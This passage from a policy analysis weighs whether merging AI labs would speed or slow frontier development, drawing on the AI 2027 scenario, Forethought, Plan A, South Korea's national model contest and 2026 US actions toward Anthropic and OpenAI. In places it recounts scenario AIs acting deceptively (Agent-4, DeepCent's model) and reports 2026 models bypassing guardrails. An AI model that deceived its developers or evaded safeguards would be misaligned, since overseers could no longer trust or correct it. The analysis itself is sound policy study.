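If *v* is 1.58 and the halt lasts three months, the merged project catches up after about eight months. The table gives the catch-up time in months for other assumptions.

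| Research elasticity | Speed after pooling | One-month halt | Three-month halt | Six-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 29.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.58 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| 0.75 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The catch-up time grows in proportion to the length of the halt, and it grows very quickly when the elasticity is low. At an elasticity of 0.25, a merger that stopped research for six months would put the project behind for almost two and a half years.

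One comparison in *AI 2027* points to a high elasticity. In August 2027 DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and progresses at half the pace, which the AI Futures Project attributes mainly to its shortage of compute. If compute were the whole explanation, the elasticity would be 1. But DeepCent also has weaker AIs, so the effect of compute alone is probably smaller. However, an AI-run lab may depend on compute more than a human-run one, because it has plenty of researchers but too few chips to test their ideas. In September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at about 50 times human thinking speed, but they speed up its algorithmic progress only about 50 times because experiments need so much compute.

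The formula also treats all compute as research compute. If half of OpenBrain's original compute served customers and all of the new compute went to research, the project's research compute would quadruple. At an elasticity of 0.5, its speed would then double, and it would make up a three-month halt in six months. The gain would be smaller if the project had to keep serving the customers of the five closed companies.

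AI 2027 describes no halt in research during the merger. OpenBrain has its computing advantage over DeepCent by December, and by February 2028, about three months after the merger began, its new system, Safer-3, speeds up research by a factor of 200. At an elasticity of 0.5, the merger could have made up for a halt of little more than a month by then. The mergers at Google and in South Korea each took more than a year.

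The interruption might be shorter when AIs do most of the work, because a change of management wouldn't distract them. In the scenario, removing every human researcher from OpenBrain in June 2027 would halve the speed of its research. If the merger distracted all the people but left the AIs working, research might run at half speed for three months instead of stopping, and the project would catch up after about five and a half months. Even then, engineers would have to move models between different kinds of chips and bring the new data centres up to OpenBrain's security standards.

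Pooling compute doesn't immediately restore the speed that OpenBrain gave up. Replacing Agent-4 with Safer-1 cut the research multiplier from 70 to 20. Multiplying 20 by 1.58 to account for the pooled compute gives about 32, which is less than half of 70. In the other ending, where the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 and nobody merges the labs, superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every mental task) arrives in December 2027. The ending with the merger is slower because of the decision to shut down Agent-4, not the merger. If OpenBrain had merged with its rivals and kept Agent-4, the extra compute would have sped up the race.

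### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that the merged project uses its chips as well as OpenBrain did. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined that assumption in its 2024 note on whether the West should have a single AGI project. It agreed that pooling compute would speed up development but expected a centralized project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative, and it could not tell which effects would be larger.

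Even modest bureaucracy greatly affects the result. If the merged project permanently lost 20 percent of its efficiency, its speed would fall from 1.58 to 1.26 times OpenBrain's, and the catch-up time after a three-month halt would rise from about eight months to fourteen. If it lost 37 percent, the gain from pooling would disappear and the project would never catch up. A 20 percent loss doesn't seem extreme for a project that answers to a committee of up to twenty rival executives and politicians.

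The effect of losing variety is harder to quantify. Suppose six companies each try a different approach to the same problem, and each has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 47 percent. If a merged project backs only two of the approaches and doubles the chance of each by giving it more compute, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36 percent. The project could keep all six approaches, but it would then have to divide its compute among them and lose much of the benefit of pooling it. Google's merged lab showed this danger in 2025, when it concentrated on chat while its rivals moved ahead in coding.

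However, this example exaggerates what separate labs contribute, because they keep their discoveries secret for as long as they can. A breakthrough at a trailing company advances the frontier only if it carries that company past the leader or the leader learns about it, whereas a merged project can use every discovery at once.

A merger may not end the rivalry between its members. Forethought expects some racing between teams inside a single project. In *AI 2027*, the merged leadership is full of big egos and conflicts, and some executives end up with titles that soon stop mattering. A team that wanted its model to become the project's next flagship would have much the same reason to hurry as an independent lab, but it would be less able to do so because shared management could set one pace for everyone.

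Competition can also improve safety. Rival companies have reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project would lose these incentives along with the harmful ones. Forethought therefore thinks a single project should be compared with several well-regulated ones, and that regulation could feasibly limit the worst effects of racing.

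Forethought's best guess is that centralization would probably do more harm than good, although it calls the question very unclear and its own note rough. Its main concern is concentration of power rather than speed. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose wrongdoing, and its close ties to the government would make it easier for a small group to seize power. The same danger appears in *AI 2027*, where a few leaders fantasise about taking over the world after the merger, and the shared conversation logs are one of the few things in their way. Forethought considered checks and balances, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but doubted that a project with so much power would keep respecting them.

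### China's response

The effect on total progress also depends on what China does. Forethought points out that faster American development could reduce racing, because a country with a longer lead can use some of it to be cautious just before AI becomes most dangerous. But China might merge its own labs in response, try harder to steal the American models, or slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

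Suppose that the leading labs in both countries would need 24 months to reach a dangerous level of capability. If the American labs merge, lose three months to reorganisation and then work 1.58 times as fast, they arrive after about 18 months, almost six months before China. If China also merges its labs, doubles the compute of its leading project and loses three months, it arrives after about 20 months. The American lead shrinks to less than two months, and both countries reach the dangerous level at least four months earlier than without the mergers. If China had reorganised in advance, it would arrive after 17 months, before the United States.

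In *AI 2027*, China merges its labs first. China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and over a year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The collective's share of the country's AI compute roughly doubles, from almost half to nearly all. DeepCent also narrows OpenBrain's lead from six months to two, but a theft probably did more than the merger to narrow it, since Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's main models in February 2027. In August, even with its compute centralised, DeepCent is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, because the merger pools China's chips without adding to them.

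The American merger then frightens China. OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute, and because AIs do all the research on both sides, human ingenuity can no longer make up the difference. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get an agreement. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and a regulator, but the two governments don't trust each other enough to agree on any of them. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25 percent, and later by 40. DeepCent suspects that its AI is as deceptive as Agent-4 was, but it can't stop to find out without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick safety method that merely looks promising.

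AI 2027 is a scenario, so the reactions it describes aren't evidence of how China would behave. They do show a drawback that the pooling calculation can't account for. The merger gives the American project enough of an advantage to be careful, but leaves its rival with less room for caution than before. Forethought adds that a government that had merged its labs to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, however long its lead. In the scenario, OpenBrain avoids this problem only because it had already slowed down.

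### One national project or many companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028 resembles the merger in *AI 2027* but allows much more time. In *The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that no start-up could be trusted to handle superintelligence. He thought the leading labs might agree more or less voluntarily to merge into the national effort, perhaps through a joint venture with the large cloud companies. Like Forethought, he thought the government could use part of a long lead over China to improve safety.

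Lab leaders who believe the forecast have a motive that OpenBrain's rivals in the scenario never have. A chief executive who read it in 2024 and found it convincing had three or four years to prepare, though the prize of control would be small if the labs merged as equals in a joint venture. Official proposals also added to the expectation of a merger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

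The AI Futures Project now recommends something close to the opposite. *AI 2040* sets out what the group calls Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The AI Futures Project says that, in this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments, and the agreement delays it until 2040. Plan A is a recommendation and Aschenbrenner's essay is a forecast, so both could be right, since a merger may be likely even if it is a bad idea.

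Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba would still train the models, but in data centres that both countries can inspect and under a ceiling on capability that both raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AIs as able as the most brilliant people and use them to work on safety. The two governments would not need to trust each other, because *Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The time such a project would need also limits how long the delay can last.

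Plan A would remove most of the reason to race for the lead role. It calls for total research transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this means everyone can see roughly what any AI researcher can see, from training code to designs, and can run the same experiments. A lab that made a discovery could not keep its rivals from using it. In the formula from the first section, an extra push would do little to raise a lab's chance of being ahead, and with no merger there would be no merged body to control. Publishing everything would normally speed up research, because nobody would have to repeat work that a rival had already done, but the ceiling would keep the total pace down.

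The AI policy researcher Séb Krier objects that the plan would let a small elite decide which research to permit and how much computing power the world may have. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan creates no global planner, since American and Chinese regulators would coordinate to ban only egregiously dangerous lines of research. Because the research is public, others could see the evidence for a ban. This answers the objection about secrecy better than the one about concentrated power, because two governments that must agree before anyone can exceed the ceiling would have more control over the speed of AI than any national champion.

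A reader who commented on the plan's announcement complained that the scenario leaves out a simple government takeover of the AI companies, although the political motives for one are strong. AI companies are unpopular, presidential candidates will compete to offer the most dramatic solution, and a government that believed in superintelligence would hardly leave it in private hands while negotiating with China. Alexander's account shows how a deal could coexist with private companies, since inspectors need access to the data centres but don't need to own them. But it doesn't rule out a panicked takeover before the deal is ready.

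Larsen (2026), a co-author of *Plan A*, notes there that nobody has publicly worked through any competing proposal, including Aschenbrenner's, as a scenario in nearly as much depth, and would like others to do so. A detailed scenario of a national project would have to name the lab that leads it, explain how officials choose that lab, and describe what the other labs do in the years before the choice. *AI 2027* avoids those questions by giving one company a lead that nobody can challenge.

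A lab leader who expected Plan A's agreement in 2029 would gain little lasting advantage from being ahead when it was signed, because the other labs would soon have the same research. A leader who expected a takeover instead would still have a strong reason to be ahead. If lab leaders thought both were possible, they could keep racing until one was clearly impossible. After a deal, a merger would no longer bring powerful AI much sooner, since even a project with 2.5 times the compute would have to wait for both governments to raise the ceiling.

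## South Korea's contest to choose national AI developers, 2025 and 2026

South Korea is choosing its national AI developers in a knockout contest. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams to build large AI models, and it planned to drop one about every six months until two remained. The ministry does not merge the losers with the winners, so the contest is evidence about whether companies race to be selected, but not about what a merger does to them. Unlike Google's labs in 2023, the Korean teams knew from the start that they were competing for a place and roughly how the judges would score them.

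By December 2026 the ministry had cut three teams, including the one whose model scored highest on a leading international index, and was planning a single, much larger project.

### Rules and rewards

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) counted fifteen applicants. The five winning teams were led by Naver Cloud, part of the country's main search company; LG AI Research; the mobile operator SK Telecom; NC AI, which belongs to a games company; and the start-up Upstage. The Asia Business Daily listed the internet company Kakao and the small start-up Motif Technologies among the losers. The ministry wanted the teams to train models from scratch and reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models.

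The rewards were chips, data and help with hiring. For the first round, the government offered Upstage, NC AI and LG either 512 Nvidia B200 chips or 1,024 older H100s each. Naver and SK Telecom got none in 2025 because they were renting those chips to the government. All five teams shared data that the government bought for 10 billion won, as well as broadcast video worth another 20 billion. Each team also had 2.8 billion won for its own data sets. Only Upstage asked for help recruiting researchers from abroad. Kan and colleagues put the total government budget at about $350 million, which is very small by the standards of American labs.

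Staying in the contest mattered much more to some teams than to others. In the third round, which began in September 2026, each remaining team gets about 1,000 B200 chips. Renting them for six months costs the government about 40 billion won ($30 million) a team, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). Motif, a start-up, used about $15 million of computing for its latest model, including experiments, so one round of support could pay for two such models. SK Telecom's parent group plans to build 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2029, so the title of national AI developer was probably worth more to SK Telecom than the chips.

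The ministry scores each team out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the opinion of ten outside experts and 25 for users. It originally planned to name the two finalists by the end of 2026 and support them throughout 2027.

### The first cut

The first results came in January 2026. LG came first with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, and got all 25 of the users' points, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. NC AI came last and was eliminated. The ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud, which would otherwise have gone through, because its model used already trained encoders from the Chinese company Alibaba. Encoders turn images and sound into a form that a language model can process. The encoders' licence allowed Naver Cloud to use them, but the ministry wanted every team to train its components itself from scratch.

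Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. Kan and colleagues report that the rules on borrowing were unclear and that the ministry settled them only after the teams had submitted their models. Borrowed parts save time, so a team in a hurry had good reason to use them, but without clear rules it had no way to judge the risk.

With three teams left instead of the planned four, the ministry offered the vacant place to any qualified company, including the two it had just cut. Naver accepted the decision and declined to try again. It already had chips, and a second public failure might have hurt it more than the support would have helped. Motif, which had lost in August 2025, took the place in February 2026.

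### How the highest-scoring model lost

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif from the contest. The start-up's new model, Motif 3, had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, ten points more than any other team's model. Han and Kim (2026) obtained Motif's marks and reported them in *Second Round of Dokpamo*. The ministry released the averages two days after the decision, and 서 (2026) reported them in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

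| Part of the score | Maximum | Motif | Average of the four teams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 | 9.48 | +2.42 |
| Tests by a Korean state agency | 15 | 12.7 | 13.05 | −0.35 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 28.75 | −1.65 |
| Specialist users | 15 | 8.4 | 10.53 | −2.13 |
| General public | 10 | 5.7 | 7.03 | −1.33 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 68.84 | −3.04 |

Motif's ten-point lead on the index was worth only about 2.5 points in the contest, because the ministry divided the index score by four. The best model in the world scored 63 on the index, which would have earned it less than 16 of the 25 points. The three surviving teams averaged about 69.9 points overall. To reach that average by raising only its index score, Motif would have needed about 63, the same as the world's best model.

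A different way of converting scores into points might have saved Motif. If the ministry had given the best of the four models the full 25 points and scored the others in proportion, Motif would have been only 0.4 points below the average. It could still have come last, depending on how the other three totals were spread.

Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said that no single part was decisive and that Motif's model was technically excellent but less usable than the others. Kan and colleagues found the result baffling. The users knew whose model they were testing, which may have favoured famous companies, and the experts scored loosely defined qualities such as "ecosystem impact". Kan and colleagues also heard that the experts worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad, although the rules required every team to publish its technology.

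The ministry had a reasonable case for not relying on the index. A model's score can change a lot with the mix of tests in the index, while the state agency's tests cover Korean language, safety and reliability (The Asia Business Daily, *Government*, 2026). But a national contest that leaves 60 of 100 points to opinion is bound to produce disputes. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores and criteria (Lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026). LG had similarly contested the consultancy's verdict in the 1998 chip merger. Motif did not get its place back, and in October the contest still had three teams.

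Motif's defeat weakens the premise that a technical advantage determines who is chosen. A team well ahead on the index would have gained more by pleasing the 49 start-up founders who served as specialist users than by training for several more months.

### What the teams built

The teams released their models in December 2025 and July 2026, in time for the assessments. All four July models were open, so anyone could download them. Model size is usually given in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The last column compares each model with Claude Opus, which had the highest score in the ministry's August 2026 comparison.

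| Team | Model | Parameters (billions) | Index score | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 314 | 47 | 75% |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 | 37 | 59% |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 | 35 | 56% |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 | 31 | 49% |

The two start-ups beat the two conglomerates with models less than half the size. Motif has fewer than 30 employees and had raised only $17 million. Its first model, released in June 2025, had 2.6 billion parameters, so Motif 3 is about 120 times as large.

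The teams' improvement between rounds is harder to judge because the ministry changed the tests. LG earned 33.6 of the 40 benchmark points in January, while no team reached 30 in August. The first round used 13 common international tests and let teams earn ten points against their own targets. For the second, the ministry replaced both with the Artificial Analysis index.

Rapid progress elsewhere put the original goal out of reach. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) calculated that a Korean model would have needed more than 57 points on the index to reach 95 percent of frontier performance. The threshold is about 60 when measured against Claude Opus. According to Yoo's *South Korea advances three teams to final stage of sovereign AI-model project* (2026), the government said the teams' new models were narrowing the gap. The same day, the ministry said it might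 restructure the whole project because the gap was so large.

The South Korean models compared better with other open models. Motif 3 outscored the best American ones, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and trailed only Chinese models. But neither American company depends on open models for its main business, so the comparison makes Motif look slightly stronger than it is. The contest did not advance the global frontier, though it may have advanced South Korea's.

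Even the domestic gain is hard to attribute to racing, because the ministry handed out chips and prizes together. Motif is the best example. The ministry gave each team 768 B200s in the second round, and Kan and colleagues report that Motif had access to exactly 768. If these were the state's chips, Motif may have advanced quickly because it finally had enough compute, and it might have done as well with a grant and no contest.

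SK Telecom's case comes closer to showing the effect of a prize alone, because the company received no state chips in 2025. Its model still tied with LG's for first place in the state agency's tests that winter. But SK Telecom had been training language models since before ChatGPT, so it would probably have built another one without the contest. The contest may have affected the model's release date more than the work itself.

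### What the scoring rewarded

The companies that advanced put a good deal of effort into things other than capability. Upstage arranged to connect its model to the web portal Daum and worked with a Korean chip designer, FuriosaAI. SK Telecom's models were used in defence and in large commercial services. LG presented a plan for working with international organisations. The experts praised all of this, which fits the government's aim of getting companies and public bodies to use Korean AI. Upstage advanced without coming first in any of the five parts of the score.

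Around the time of a large AI conference in South Korea in July, the American data company AfterQuery reportedly approached the teams and offered data and methods that could raise their scores on particular tests. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis checked whether any team had trained its model to the test, and found no evidence of systematic memorisation. People in the industry replied that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers and can't tell what data the model was trained on. 서 (2026) described the dispute in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*.

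People at two of the surviving companies then called for changes to the scoring weights in the third round, and one of them wanted benchmarks to count for less. They had an interest in this because all three survivors had trailed Motif on the index. The ministry was consulting the three teams about the new criteria for this final round, so they had a say in how they would be judged.

Outside experts also wanted less reliance on a single index, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. One of them, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, warned that the national budget would otherwise be optimised for a foreign leaderboard. Lee suggested giving the index a weight of 20 to 30 percent at most, though its weight was already 25 percent. Lee also proposed a bigger change, which was to measure usability by response times, running costs and results in real workplaces instead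 of by impressions. Teams could prepare for such a test, and losers would find it harder to call the result unfair.

### After elimination

The eliminated companies lost chips, and Ryu admitted in October that the contest had also created a stigma for them. Ryu said the ministry had seen this risk from the beginning but could not avoid it with so few resources to share. Motif got no special help, although it can apply to other government programmes. Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave the country to find money and compute, which would deprive South Korea of the team that had achieved the most with the fewest resources. Motif said only that it would keep developing models for the world market.

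On 26 August, the last day for applications to a state project on AI for cybersecurity, Naver Cloud joined a group of LG companies that included its former rival LG AI Research. SK Telecom recruited Upstage the same day, as 최 (2026) reported in *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'*. This left two groups competing, where three had looked likely.

Each of these alliances covers only one project, and the companies remain separate. SK Telecom and Upstage were still competing in the main contest, where at most two of the three teams could remain. But the episode shows that Korean AI companies will pool their models and staff within a day when they think a joint bid is more likely to win.

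### One frontier project

At the August briefing, ministry officials questioned the design of their own contest. Ryu reported growing agreement that the country should stop spreading chips among rival teams and concentrate on one effort to build a model comparable to those at the frontier. Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy bureau, suggested that several companies could form a joint company or one company could lead. A joint company would be a partial consolidation, because its members would combine their frontier work but keep their other businesses.

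For a few weeks it was unclear whether the final round would take place. At the end of September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised to complete it (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). On 2 October Ryu announced that the contest would continue alongside a new frontier project. The state would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in equity, most of it for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and private investors would have to match the sum. Ryu said the competing teams themselves thought the frontier required this approach (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

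Even for this project, Ryu hoped only for something close to the best Chinese open models and called parity with the American companies unrealistic, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

Most of the extra speed would come from new funding rather than pooling. Under Gan's assumption about returns to compute, one project with the three teams' pooled chips would be about 1.7 times as fast as a single team is now. With 10,000 chips, it would be about 3.2 times as fast, not counting the newer chips' higher performance. If the ministry divided those 10,000 chips equally among three teams, each would still be 1.8 times as fast as now.

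That gain comes with the risk of choosing the wrong team. If the ministry had picked a single champion in January 2026, it would have picked LG, whose next model had the lowest index score of the four. Motif would never have entered, and the country's best model on the index would probably not exist in its present form. LG did come first with the experts and the general public in August, so not everyone would have thought it a bad choice.

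Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two finalists. It changed its mind because increasing their chips from about 1,000 to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, as 이 (2026) reported in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 기업 몰아주기 우려에 사업 구조 변경"*. The ministry now intends to hold an open call for bids, with no automatic place for finalists. This is fairer to outsiders such as Naver and Motif, but makes winning the original contest worth much less. Under the earlier plan, the runner-up would have received at least ten times the chips that the published rules promised.

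The need for private money may matter more than the final scores. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that lawmaker Park Jeong-ha spoke of 11 trillion won from private investors on top of 5 trillion from the state, and feared that the resulting company would have a monopoly. Although Ryu has promised start-ups a fair chance, a company like Motif could hardly raise trillions of won alone, so the conglomerates would have a strong claim to lead even if a start-up had the better model.

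Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, which includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent to build a top-level model, as 김 (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. The ministry had planned to invite bids as soon as the budget passed. As of early December, no teams had merged, and the latest statement on a joint company came from Bae, who said in October that the matter was still under discussion.

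The ministry now expects to name the two finalists in mid-February 2027, so the three teams may have to bid for the larger frontier project before they know whether they are finalists. Finalists can join that project if selected, or adapt their models for particular industries. Ryu was considering whether to give finalists priority in the selection. If the ministry gives them a large advantage, all three teams will have a strong reason to work hard in January, since only slight differences separated them in August. If it gives them none, a team might do better to spend the month looking for investors.

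## American AI labs and the prospect of state control, 2025 and 2026

Unlike the teams in South Korea's contest, American labs have not been told that officials are choosing among them. During 2026 the US government threatened to use an emergency law against Anthropic, imposed export controls that took the company's best models offline for most of June, discussed owning shares in several labs and signed a safety accord with the largest ones. It has not proposed to merge them or said how it would pick a leader, so any lab that raced for that role in this period was acting on a guess.

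### What a race for the lead role would look like

Competition for customers already makes labs release models quickly, hire one another's researchers and buy as many chips as they can. Evidence that a lab is also racing to become the national champion would have to come from behaviour that this competition doesn't explain. For example, a lab might speed up its work just after news that made a merger more likely, ask the government for a role that shut out its rivals, or buy a rival to become too large to absorb. Its leaders might also tell the public that their lab is the natural place to base a national project.

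A speed-up would be the most direct evidence that a lab is racing, but it is very hard to detect. A flagship model takes months to train, so a decision in June to go faster might not show until autumn, and by then several labs would have released new models anyway. A bid for an exclusive role is easier to see, although a lab might want one just for the money.

The lack of a public bid for an exclusive role is also weaker evidence than it seems that a lab's leaders aren't racing for the lead role. Suppose an observer starts with a 30 percent chance that they are racing partly for that role, and expects a public bid 50 percent of the time if they are and 20 percent of the time if they aren't. Finding no bid then lowers the observer's estimate only to 21 percent.

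Actions that would hurt a lab's chances of becoming the national champion are also evidence about its leader's aims. A leader who hoped to run a national project would have good reason not to sue the government, ask it to treat all labs alike, or call for a pause while their lab was behind.

### What the government did

The Trump administration at first left the labs alone. In January 2025 the president ordered officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI, and a White House plan that July described a race for global dominance, mainly with China. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) attributes the later change in policy to models that bypassed their guardrails and to disputes over who sets the rules for military AI.

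| Date in 2026 | Government action | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Threatens to use the Defense Production Act | Anthropic |
| 4 March | Confirms Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk | Anthropic |
| Early May | Announces agreements to test models | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| 2 June | Sets up voluntary government review before release | Developers of the most capable models |
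| 5 June | Trump says the government may take shares | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others |
| June | Restricts exports of two Claude models | Anthropic |
| 29 September | Signs the White House Accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia |
| October | Announces an AI task force | None named |
| Early December | Reportedly asks for a pause in cryptography research | OpenAI, Anthropic |

The export controls probably did the most to make a merger under pressure possible. They were the first that the United States had applied to an AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, and they left Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disabled worldwide. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that the government lifted them after weeks of talks, once Anthropic had created more cybersecurity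 safeguards. South Korea had similar power over LG in 1998 through the banks. An American lab with plenty of cash might survive a credit freeze, but it can't easily last long without its main product.

Officials used this power to get safeguards, though, not to bring labs together. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* suggested that the controls could be a step towards public shareholding, but expressed doubt that the government would ever get its stakes. That same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. Interventions like these reduce the value of a technical lead, because the government can hold back whichever lab is ahead.

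The June order assigned the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, to decide which models are advanced enough for review. A memorandum four days later let the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly acted against its policy. Neither document treats the labs as parts of one project. The memorandum does reward compliance, however, and a lab could comply without improving its models.

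In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies agreed to independent audits and promised to work to keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that it refers vaguely to future laws, which leaves room for stricter rules later. As Gan points out, the Accord lets each lab choose its own speed. It also leaves the signatories as separate companies. The Accord may have made a merger less likely for now by offering self-regulation as an answer to that summer's safety failures.

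Trump said the same day that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In October he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force, the Washington Examiner reported. The task force could one day plan a merger, but creating it did not transfer any chips or researchers. The New York Times reported the NSA's request for a pause in cryptography research in early December. The request concerned one field of research at two companies and would slow them down rather than combine them.

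### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model that the military used in its classified systems. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. On Tuesday 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday evening to back down. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described two possible penalties. The Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would require other military contractors to certify that their work did not involve Claude, or it could use the Defense Production Act to make the company build a version of Claude without the safeguards.

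In the AI 2027 story, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close five companies' projects. Hegseth wanted much less from Anthropic, and even that might have failed in court. A defence consultant told Axios that Anthropic could argue that the act is meant to speed up production of goods already on sale and doesn't cover custom software. Under that reading, an order to merge with a competitor would be even harder to defend.

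Anthropic's technical advantage gave it some protection at first. A defence official told Axios, "The problem for these guys is they are that good." But the Pentagon was already speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google about classified work, and xAI had recently signed a contract to do such work. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that the Pentagon mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security.

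Two days after the ultimatum, Amodei (2026) refused it in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) He called the threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The statement is also the closest the lab has come to claiming to be the natural national project. In it, Amodei said that Anthropic was the first frontier company on the government's classified networks, the first at the National Laboratories and the first to build custom models for national security customers.

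But Amodei used those firsts to argue for keeping a contract. He did not ask to be the only supplier, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another if it preferred. After Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic, the Pentagon sent a letter confirming the designation, and Amodei announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the company would go to court. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

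If Anthropic's leaders had expected the same officials to choose the head of a merged lab soon, they would have had strong reasons to settle. Either they didn't expect that, or they cared more about the two restrictions than about their chances of being chosen. The dispute supports the premise that lab leaders value control over how AI is used, but Anthropic was defending control it already had.

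Labs trying to guess how the government would choose a national champion could learn from February that capability does not make up for refusing the government's terms. In jhallard's framing, Anthropic was capable but unwilling, and the Pentagon turned to more willing companies. But officials did not give up the best models altogether. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* relayed reports in June that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations, possibly with help from company staff working at the agency.

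By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported, but it did not replace Anthropic with another favoured lab. It promised that it "will no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Depending on one supplier had just hurt the Pentagon, so it has a reason to keep several independent ones. That counts against a merger, at least while officials remember the dispute.

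### OpenAI's contract and its offer of shares

Of the events in the record, OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon looks most like an attempt to take a rival's place. On Friday 27 February, Altman told employees that an agreement was emerging, and he announced it a few hours later. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reported that the announcement came hours after Trump ended Anthropic's contracts. Altman later conceded that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and said hurrying had been a mistake, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems*.

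OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had asked the government to offer all AI labs the same terms and to try to resolve the government's dispute with Anthropic. It also told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. OpenAI had a reason to publish this whatever its motives were, since many of its employees sympathised with Anthropic. But helping competitors get the same contract doesn't fit a bid to become the only national lab.

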